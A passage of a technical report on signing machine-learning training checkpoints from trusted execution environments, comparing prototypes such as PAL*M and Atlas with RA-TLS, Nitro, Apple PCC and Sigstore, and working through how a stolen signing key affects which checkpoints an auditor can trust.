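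The result doesn't match the ordinary hash that a dataset's publisher might have announced. PAL\*M can produce a separate attestation that links the two. This took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of books. At that rate the full collection would take over nine hours, but this would only need to be done once.

Anyone with the quote and the certificates can check the signature later, but the challenge, like any nonce, means little to a later reader, especially if the developer ordered its own training run and so picked the challenge. The prototype also uses an NVIDIA online service to check the GPU's token, so a reader years later would need that service or a saved copy of its response.

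PAL\*M's record of training lists the data, settings, architecture, tokenizer and trained model, but not the optimizer state. For a checkpoint from the middle of a run, the record also needs a hash of that state. Otherwise, someone could alter the state before the run resumed, and the hashes in the record wouldn't reveal the change.

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, which, like ProVerif, searches for logical flaws. Their model treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one trusted unit, and they exclude physical attacks, including swapped GPUs and devices on the memory bus. The Tamarin result therefore doesn't rule out the TEE.fail attack on dstack. Both prototypes ran on a fifth-generation Xeon, the generation from which TEE.fail extracted a certification key.

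### A signing key made in the TEE

Atlas (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a prototype from Intel Labs, covers data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. A client program hashes all inputs and outputs of each stage. When the stage ends, the program writes a record of what happened and signs it with a key generated in the TEE. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a reader can trace a model back through earlier stages to its data.

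Atlas uses a key that resembles an RA-TLS key but signs records instead of a handshake. It issues tokens that list the public key along with information about the TEE and its software. The TDX quote itself should cover that key.

Atlas stores the signed records in a modified version of Rekor, which checks the signatures and measurements before it accepts an entry. Such a log can show that a record existed by a certain date, which an RA-TLS certificate can't. Spoczynski and colleagues treat the log's operator as trusted and the model's producer as a possible attacker, yet they expect model vendors to run some of these logs. An auditor investigating a vendor should therefore rely on a log that the vendor doesn't control.

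The larger gap is that Atlas leaves GPU execution outside the part it trusts, as Chantasantitam and colleagues point out. Spoczynski and colleagues themselves list GPU attestation as an unsolved integration problem. For a model trained on GPUs, Atlas would attest the software that managed the training but not the hardware that did most of the arithmetic. Chantasantitam and colleagues also note that hashing whole files misses changes to data that training samples from disk.

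Duddu and colleagues considered a signing key for inference, which may take less than a millisecond, while generating a quote takes about 30 milliseconds. Signing in software took less than 5 milliseconds. As with Nitro documents, the time saved hardly matters for checkpoints.

### What the overhead figures measure

| System | Hardware | Model | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Intel Xeon with SGX, no GPU | Image classifier, 14.7 million parameters | 1.4 seconds on 10.7 hours of training |
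| Atlas | Intel Xeon with TDX | BERT, a language model, fine-tuned | Under 8 percent, in preliminary tests |
| PAL\*M | Intel Xeon with TDX, one NVIDIA H100 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3 seconds on 6.7 hours with the data in memory; 24 minutes with the data on disk |
| PAL\*M | The same | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | About 30 seconds on 4.5 hours with the data in memory; under 4 minutes with the data on disk |

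The added time for Laminator and PAL\*M comes from hashing and requesting evidence. The comparison runs were already inside a TEE, so the figures exclude the slowdown from the TEE. Spoczynski and colleagues cite work by Chrapek and others in which this slowdown stayed under 10 percent for models such as Llama 2 on SGX and TDX.

Hashing records from disk slows a job proportionally more when the job does little computation. Computing statistics about the full BookCorpus took 577 minutes with PAL\*M and 332 without it. Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of 42.5 percent because they divide the added time by the longer runtime, but the job took 74 percent longer with PAL\*M. Their headline figure of less than 11 percent applies to what they call common operations, such as training and fine-tuning.

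Hashing the weights takes longer as the model grows. In the inference tests, measuring the 15 GB Llama model took about 27 seconds. At that rate, a 1.5 TB checkpoint would take about 45 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) identifies CPU hashing as a bottleneck for models that often exceed 100 GB, and proposes hashing on GPUs with hardware attestation. A program can also split a checkpoint into files and hash them in parallel, since an OpenSSF manifest lists each file separately.

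None of these tests resembles the training of a frontier model, which runs on thousands of GPUs. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest its own share of the data, because multiset hashes combine easily, but they leave the problem of a corrupted machine for later work. Newer hardware removes one obstacle, since Blackwell systems in confidential mode encrypt the links between GPUs as well as the link to the CPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. A reader would still need evidence that every server in the run was using the approved program.

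### Checking an ordinary GPU instead

Some designs leave the GPU outside the trusted environment and check its work. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) applies this to differentially private training, which adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one training record. A CPU TEE holds the model, the optimizer state and the source of randomness. An untrusted GPU computes the gradients, and the TEE recomputes a random sample of them. Since the TEE holds the full training state, it could hash a checkpoint directly. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, also use ordinary accelerators, but their TEE recomputes selected parts of the training afterwards, using hashes recorded during the run.

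Random checks catch repeated cheating much more reliably than a single falsified step. If a verifier checks each step independently with 1 percent probability, a trainer who falsifies 500 steps has less than a 1 percent chance of going undetected, compared with 99 percent for a trainer who falsifies only one.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that keeps a signed, append-only record of every training step without using TEE hardware. Each entry contains a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. The fingerprints after one step must match those before the next, so a trainer can't change the model between steps unnoticed. The system also replays randomly selected steps to check the calculation.

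Liu and Sharma tested it on models of up to 2.02 billion parameters, including runs split across several GPUs. The largest run took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This is slower than PAL\*M's training test, but it works on hardware developers already own.

The signing key is the weak point, because the trainer controls the machine and the practical version hides the key in obfuscated software. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't extract or imitate this software, though their formal proofs avoid the assumption by using a slower cryptographic method. That is a lot to assume about a developer with full access to the machine and a strong reason to cheat. A TEE at least makes the developer attack a chip.

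### Prototypes and products

Laminator, Atlas and PAL\*M are research prototypes, while the signatures in regular use are company signatures. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025, but only just before publication, not during training. IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints it publishes on Hugging Face and still describes the feature as experimental.

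A few companies offer something closer to attested training. Phala's *Private Training* advertises fine-tuning on clusters of attested NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which produces an encrypted checkpoint and a signed manifest. Each data owner encrypts its data so that only an approved combination of software, training script and settings can decrypt it. This is the key-broker model from Confidential Containers, with the approvals recorded on a blockchain. These are Phala's own claims, and the service relies on dstack, the software that Chuang and colleagues deceived with forged evidence. *Verifiable AI*, from another blockchain company, Oasis, demonstrates fine-tuning a model on an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine with an H100 and publishing the model's provenance on a blockchain.

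Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes using confidential computing to run a trained model, not to record how it was trained. No laboratory in these sources says it signs frontier checkpoints from a TEE, though one could be doing so without announcing it.

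## Which design choices carry over to checkpoint signing

A laboratory that wanted to sign checkpoints from a TEE would have to borrow from systems built for a different job. RA-TLS, Nitro Enclaves, Private Cloud Compute (PCC) and Confidential Containers all protect an exchange between two running machines, so the checking machine can send a random number, refuse old evidence or end the connection. Someone who checks a checkpoint two years after the run has only files and can't query the training machine, which may no longer exist. That person might be a regulator, an expert in a lawsuit or an engineer at a company that bought the model, and the developer didn't know who it would be when the checkpoint was signed.

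An enclave that only handles TLS connections can be a small program, but a training program runs for weeks alongside a machine-learning library, GPU drivers, data loaders and scripts that engineers edit when something goes wrong. Any of these might leak the signing key or cause the program to sign a false record, and every edit changes the software that a later reader has to examine.

To focus on how the key is bound to the attested environment, we assume one training machine, one signing key at a time, and a checkpoint whose hash the program has already computed. Frontier runs use thousands of GPUs, so the first assumption doesn't hold for them.

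### Four systems, five questions

| Question | RA-TLS | AWS Nitro Enclaves | Apple PCC | Confidential Containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the binding cover? | The enclave's code and a public key | The enclave image, the customer's AWS role, and a key, nonce or other data from the program | The node's software release, its certified identity and its decryption key | The guest's startup software, the hash of its settings, a nonce and a temporary key |
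| Who vouches for it? | Intel, or AMD on some newer deployments | AWS | Apple, plus Intel, NVIDIA and Google for the Google machines | The chip makers, then whoever runs the broker |
| How fresh is the proof, and who can tell? | As old as the operator's policy allows; a quote has no date | Any reader can see AWS's timestamp | The phone checks each node before it sends a request | The broker can tell from its own nonce, but nobody else can |
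| How long does the key live? | Until the enclave stops, unless the enclave seals it | Until the enclave stops, unless KMS keeps an encrypted copy | Until the node's next periodic refresh | Until the guest stops |
| What does a leak cost? | The thief can pose as the enclave until clients refuse its evidence | The thief can read secrets encrypted to the key, or sign files if it is a signing key | The thief can read requests that devices encrypted to that node | The thief can read secrets that the broker sent to that guest |

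Gu and colleagues note that a PCC node refreshes its key periodically instead of tying it to a single request. So the damage from one stolen key eventually stops, because devices switch to another.

Verifiers keep accepting a checkpoint's binding for as long as anyone cares about the file, so someone who steals the key late can still forge a checkpoint that appears to have been signed earlier. Most of the changes the borrowed designs need follow from this.

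### A new key at each start: carries over

Knauth and colleagues gave RA-TLS enclaves a new key at each start partly to avoid rollback, in which an operator gives a restarted program an old copy of its saved state. For signing, the larger benefit is that nobody can steal the key once the program stops.

A training run may go for weeks without a restart, so a key that lasts until the next crash has an unpredictable lifetime and stays in memory next to the data loaders throughout. A training program could instead make a new key after every checkpoint, request evidence for it and erase the old one. With one checkpoint a day, this requires one extra piece of evidence a day.

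A reader can't directly verify that the program erased its signing key. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a PCC node to delete a request, so deletion depends on the node's software. Erasing a signing key also depends on software, so the reader has to find the code that erases it.

Throwing away the key also doesn't prevent rollback of the weights. After a crash, the program loads its last checkpoint from storage that the operator controls. The operator could supply an older checkpoint that the previous key signed, and the restarted program couldn't detect that later ones existed. It should therefore check the signature on whatever it loads and put that checkpoint's hash in its next signed record, so that a reader can see where the run resumed. A reader who knows the date has to repeat the program's check of the old key's evidence, because a program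 in a TEE usually has no trusted clock and can't tell whether the revocation lists it receives are out of date.

A developer could also keep the key away from the rest of the training software, as Apple does with its attested keys on Google Cloud, by running the signer in its own small virtual machine and having the training program send it hashes. A bug in a data loader then couldn't leak the key. An attacker who took over the training program could still get a false hash signed, because the signer can't check what a hash represents, but only while they had access to the machine. The extra work is worthwhile for signatures that people will rely on for years.

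### Evidence that travels with the signature: carries over

An RA-TLS certificate can contain everything a client needs to verify an Intel quote, including the revocation lists and the current identity of Intel's quoting enclave. Knauth and colleagues suggested that clients cache the slow-changing parts to save space. A checkpoint archive should store those parts rather than rely on a cache, because a few kilobytes are tiny compared with the weights and the cache may not exist in two years. The archive should also include the measured software, because its hash is of little use if the software is lost.

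The package comes from the developer under examination, who could choose evidence that hides a problem. Knauth and colleagues describe an attacker who breaks a platform and then presents a revocation list from before Intel listed that platform. A TLS client can avoid this by downloading the current list. Someone reading the package later needs the list from the time of signing, to judge whether the evidence was acceptable then, and the current list, to see what problems have been found since. Intel signs each list and gives it a validity period, so the developer can't forge a list but could supply a genuine one from the wrong date. A reader who knows the signing date can reject any list offered for that date whose validity period doesn't include it.

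Adding a second hardware vendor means more material to archive. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that PCC's move to Google Cloud adds independent roots of trust but also more vendors, firmware and supply chains to rely on. The paper is about live requests, but the archive for a checkpoint signed on such a machine would need every vendor's certificates and revocation lists from the time of signing.

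None of this counts against the choice itself. A stored checkpoint needs self-contained evidence more than a TLS connection ever did.

### A nonce from the checking party: fails

A nonce proves freshness only to the party that sends it, and the future reader can't send one at signing time. An auditor who is present could, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

The nonce shows when the evidence was made, so a design that drops it needs a replacement. Two public records can replace it. The first is a value that nobody could have predicted, such as the latest root hash of a busy transparency log. If the program includes that hash in the report data, the evidence can't be older than the hash. The second is a timestamp from an outside service, which shows that the evidence existed by the time of the stamp. Together they show that the program requested the evidence between the two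 times.

The operator carries the root hash into the TEE and could supply an old one. That would only widen the interval between the hash and the timestamp, and the evidence would still have been produced within it. A reader can refuse any checkpoint whose interval is longer than a few hours.

### Short-lived platform certificates: need change

A stored Nitro attestation document fails AWS's checks by the next day, because its certificate lasts only three hours. Ten-year certificates would fix that, but they would remove the protection that short lifetimes give against a stolen signing key.

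Sigstore, the software-signing service that NVIDIA and IBM's model signatures can use, addresses this problem for files. Its certificates are valid for only ten minutes. The signer signs the file within that time and uploads it to the Rekor log with the certificate and the signature. A reader can then check whether the certificate was valid when the signer used it, even if it has since expired. Sigstore's *It’s ten o’clock, do you know where your private keys are?* argues that this removes the need to guard secrets for years or maintain revocation policies.

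Checkpoints need the same rule change, so that verifiers judge every certificate as of the proven time of signing. The proof of time has to come from someone other than the developer and the chip maker, since the developer may lie and a thief with the chip's attestation key can sign any date.

The source of the time matters. According to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, the first version of Rekor took the time from its own clock and kept it outside the append-only data, so the log's operator could change an entry's time without detection. The second version relies on a separate timestamp authority, a service that signs a hash together with the current time and that anyone can run. A developer could get stamps from two or three unrelated authorities at almost no cost, and a forger would then have to corrupt all of them.

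Sigstore recommends timestamping the signature instead of the file. Suppose a developer gets a timestamp for a doctored checkpoint file alone on Monday, then extracts the signing key from the TEE on Friday and signs the file. A reader who sees Monday's timestamp and a valid signature may conclude that the TEE signed the file on Monday. If the reader requires a timestamp on the signature, that timestamp can't be earlier than Friday.

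OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1923*, a record in a public database of software vulnerabilities, covers a related trick in which an attacker could upload a new entry to the log and substitute its time for the original entry's time. Sigstore's check still fails, because a forger can only get a genuine timestamp for the present, and by then the certificate's short life has ended.

Timestamp authorities and logs have their own keys, which can leak or expire. Red Hat's *Rotate your certificates and keys* describes how the operator of a Rekor log can freeze it, start a new log with a new key, and still let users verify entries signed with the old key. Users can therefore verify a checkpoint's log entry after the key is replaced, as long as somebody saved the old public key.

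### A public log of accepted software: needs change

Apple's public log makes it hard for the company to use a special PCC build in secret. If a developer logged each build of its training program in the same way, it would be similarly hard to hide a special build from an auditor.

Being in the log doesn't make a build trustworthy. The write-up of Mortensen's talk illustrates this with a short function that accepts a program only if its hash is both in the log and on the client's own list of reviewed builds. A phone has to decide in milliseconds, but somebody checking an old checkpoint can spend three months reading the program first. This is one of the few ways in which late verification is easier.

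A laboratory will want to keep its training software secret, so it can log the hashes publicly and show the software only to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor can confirm that the software matches the hashes, but the public has to rely on the auditor's opinion of the software. The public can verify less this way than with Apple's published images, but this is probably the most disclosure a frontier laboratory would agree to.

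The larger change is to add a second log for the checkpoints themselves, because a list of software releases doesn't show how many checkpoints a program signed, or when. The program's evidence for each new key should go into this log immediately. Each checkpoint's entry should contain the public key, the signature, and the hash of the signed record.

A timestamp authority alone would establish the date with less work, but it keeps no public list. A developer could get stamps for two versions of the same day's checkpoint and later produce whichever one suited it. If readers reject any checkpoint that isn't in the log, the developer has to commit to its versions that day. It can still log both, but an auditor can then find both.

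Public entries also show competitors that a run is under way and how often it saves. If the developer logged only a disguised identifier and explained it to the auditor later, it could also log a rival version under another disguised identifier and never mention it. Listing entries by public key is a reasonable compromise, since an auditor can then collect everything that a key signed, while competitors learn when the run saves but not what the model is.

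### A broker-held key: fails

Having a broker release one signing key to every approved guest would be most convenient for readers, but they couldn't tell from a signature which program made it. Whoever runs the broker can also use the key, and in a training run that is normally the developer the auditor is trying to check.

If an auditor runs the broker instead, the developer no longer has the key, but the auditor, or anyone who breaks into the auditor's server, can forge the developer's checkpoints. Both sides would then have reason to dispute a signature. If the training program generates its own key, neither side ever has the key, which avoids this dispute.

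Brokers still have a use in training, to release encrypted datasets to approved programs.

### A policy on measurements: needs change

AWS KMS and Trustee both compare measurements with a policy before they release a secret, and the policy isn't needed after that. A checkpoint's readers decide for themselves later whether to trust it. By then they may have learned that a build had a bug, or that the policy let the host substitute a container image, as some of Contrast's policies did in 2026. They can use that knowledge only if the archive holds the evidence and the full text of every policy that the evidence covers.

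Policies that accept anything signed with a publisher's key don't carry over, because the publisher of the training program is usually the developer.

A different problem with exact measurements is that they cover the software at launch, while engineers change training scripts during a run. An exact policy that forbade every change would push developers towards an unchanging, general-purpose launcher that can run any script, and a reader would learn almost nothing from its measurement.

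It would be better to allow changes and record them. The measured program hashes each script and settings file before using it and puts the hashes in the next checkpoint's signed record. An auditor can then see that the script changed on day 17, ask for both versions and compare them.

### A 30-day run with a stolen key

Suppose a run lasts 30 days and saves one checkpoint a day. The training program makes key A when it starts. The machine crashes on day 12 before saving that day's checkpoint, and the restarted program makes key B. Key A has signed 11 checkpoints, and key B signs the other 19. On day 20, before the daily save, a thief uses a bug to copy key B out of memory. Someone discovers the theft some months after the run ends.

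The 11 checkpoints signed with key A are safe if nobody copied that key before the restart destroyed it. But if the bug was already there on day 1, a thief with earlier access might have taken key A as well.

Without independent proof of time, all 19 of key B's checkpoints are doubtful. The thief can alter the weights from day 14, write a new record with the right step number, and sign it. The signature and the evidence both verify, but the evidence shows only that the TEE had key B. Linking each record to the checkpoint before it doesn't help on its own, since the thief can re-sign the whole sequence from day 12 onwards.

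If the developer logged each signature on the day it was made, the 8 checkpoints from days 12 to 19 can still be trusted, because their log entries predate the theft and the thief can't backdate new ones. The 11 from days 20 to 30 remain doubtful, because the thief could have signed and logged a false checkpoint on any of those days.

Logging less often leaves more checkpoints in doubt after a key is stolen. If the developer had made an entry only every seventh day, the last one before the theft would be from day 14. That entry would also protect days 12 and 13, because each record includes the hash of the previous checkpoint, but the checkpoints from days 15 to 19 would be in doubt too. Only 3 of key B's checkpoints could still be trusted, instead of 8.

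Deciding which checkpoints to keep also requires knowing when the theft happened. If investigators know only that the intruder got in between day 16 and day 20, a cautious reader keeps the 4 checkpoints from days 12 to 15. A developer that watches the log may discover the theft sooner by noticing an entry for key B that its own program didn't make.

The number of checkpoints that stand changes again if the evidence covers more than the key, or if the thief takes something worse:

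| What the thief copies on day 20 | Checkpoints that stand with no proof of time | Checkpoints that stand with signatures and evidence logged daily |
|---|---|---|
| Key B, when the evidence covers only the key | 11 | 19 |
| Key B, when each checkpoint has its own evidence containing its hash | 30 | 30 |
| The machine's attestation key | 0 | 19 |

The second row assumes that the thief copied memory but didn't control the program. A thief who controlled the program from day 20 could have requested evidence for false hashes, which would make the last 11 checkpoints doubtful.

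If the thief takes the attestation key, the log must contain the evidence as well as the signatures. Otherwise a developer could sign a false checkpoint on day 5 with an ordinary key, log the signature on time, and forge evidence naming that key after day 20.

The log's value is less clear when the developer is the thief. The developer won't report the theft, and from day 20 it can sign and log whatever it likes on schedule. The log only requires it to choose its false checkpoints during the run, before it knows what an auditor will ask. This gives some protection against changing the record after an accident or a lawsuit, but none against a fraud planned from the start.

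### Checking the day 15 checkpoint two years later

Suppose the developer followed the modified designs, with key B's evidence logged on day 12 and every signature timestamped and logged. The reader must already have the chip maker's root certificate and the public keys of the timestamp authority and the log, from some source other than the developer. The checks then go in this order:

1. Hash the checkpoint's files and compare the result with the hash in the signed record.
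2. Verify the signature on the record with key B's public key.
3. Verify the timestamp over that signature, and the log's proof that it includes the entry. This establishes that the signature existed on day 15.
4. Verify the timestamp and log entry for key B's evidence, which establish that the evidence existed on day 12.
5. Follow the evidence's certificates to the chip maker's root. Each one must have been valid on day 12, according to the revocation lists and patch information from that time.
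6. Hash key B's public key and compare it with the report data. Check that the TEE was not in debug mode.
7. Compare the measurement with the builds that the reader accepts. For a build nobody has reviewed, examine whether it generates and erases its own keys, and whether it hashes every script and settings file before use.
8. Search today's revocation lists, security advisories and incident reports for anything that affects the chip, the build or key B, and compare the date of any compromise with the dates from steps 3 and 4.
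9. Follow the records back to day 1, including the change from key A to key B, and search the log for another entry claiming the same step of the run.

The dates have to come before the certificates because the reader needs to know which date to check each certificate's validity against.

Software can do the first six steps in a few minutes, apart from the time it takes to hash a very large model. Step 7 may take an expert weeks. Step 8 has no definite end because an undiscovered theft leaves nothing to find, and a reader who repeats the step a year later may reach a different conclusion about the same file.

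When a chip maker revokes a machine without saying when its key leaked, there is no clean rule for which of the machine's checkpoints to trust. A checkpoint logged before the relevant attack was published deserves more trust than one logged later, but someone may have known about the attack earlier.

### What no binding can show

If all nine checks succeed, the reader knows, as well as the hardware allows, that a particular program signed this checkpoint by a particular day. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* distinguishes attesting a program's identity from attesting what the program means, and people have to study the program to work out its meaning.

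A hash in the record can show that the program read the same bytes as the dataset the developer disclosed. It doesn't show whether the data is poisoned, whether the developer had permission to use it, or whether someone tampered with it before the developer computed the hash.

Reviewers can miss a back door in the training code, and a TEE will run it as written. Even code with no back door, run on clean data, can produce a model that gives dangerous advice or fails outside the conditions of its training. Someone has to test the weights to find out, and the signature lets the tester confirm that they are the ones the program saved.

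Developers often start a training run from an existing model. If that model has no signed record, the chain from day 30 back to day 1 ends at a file of unknown origin, and the reader can't rule out that the starting model had already learned from data the later records don't include.
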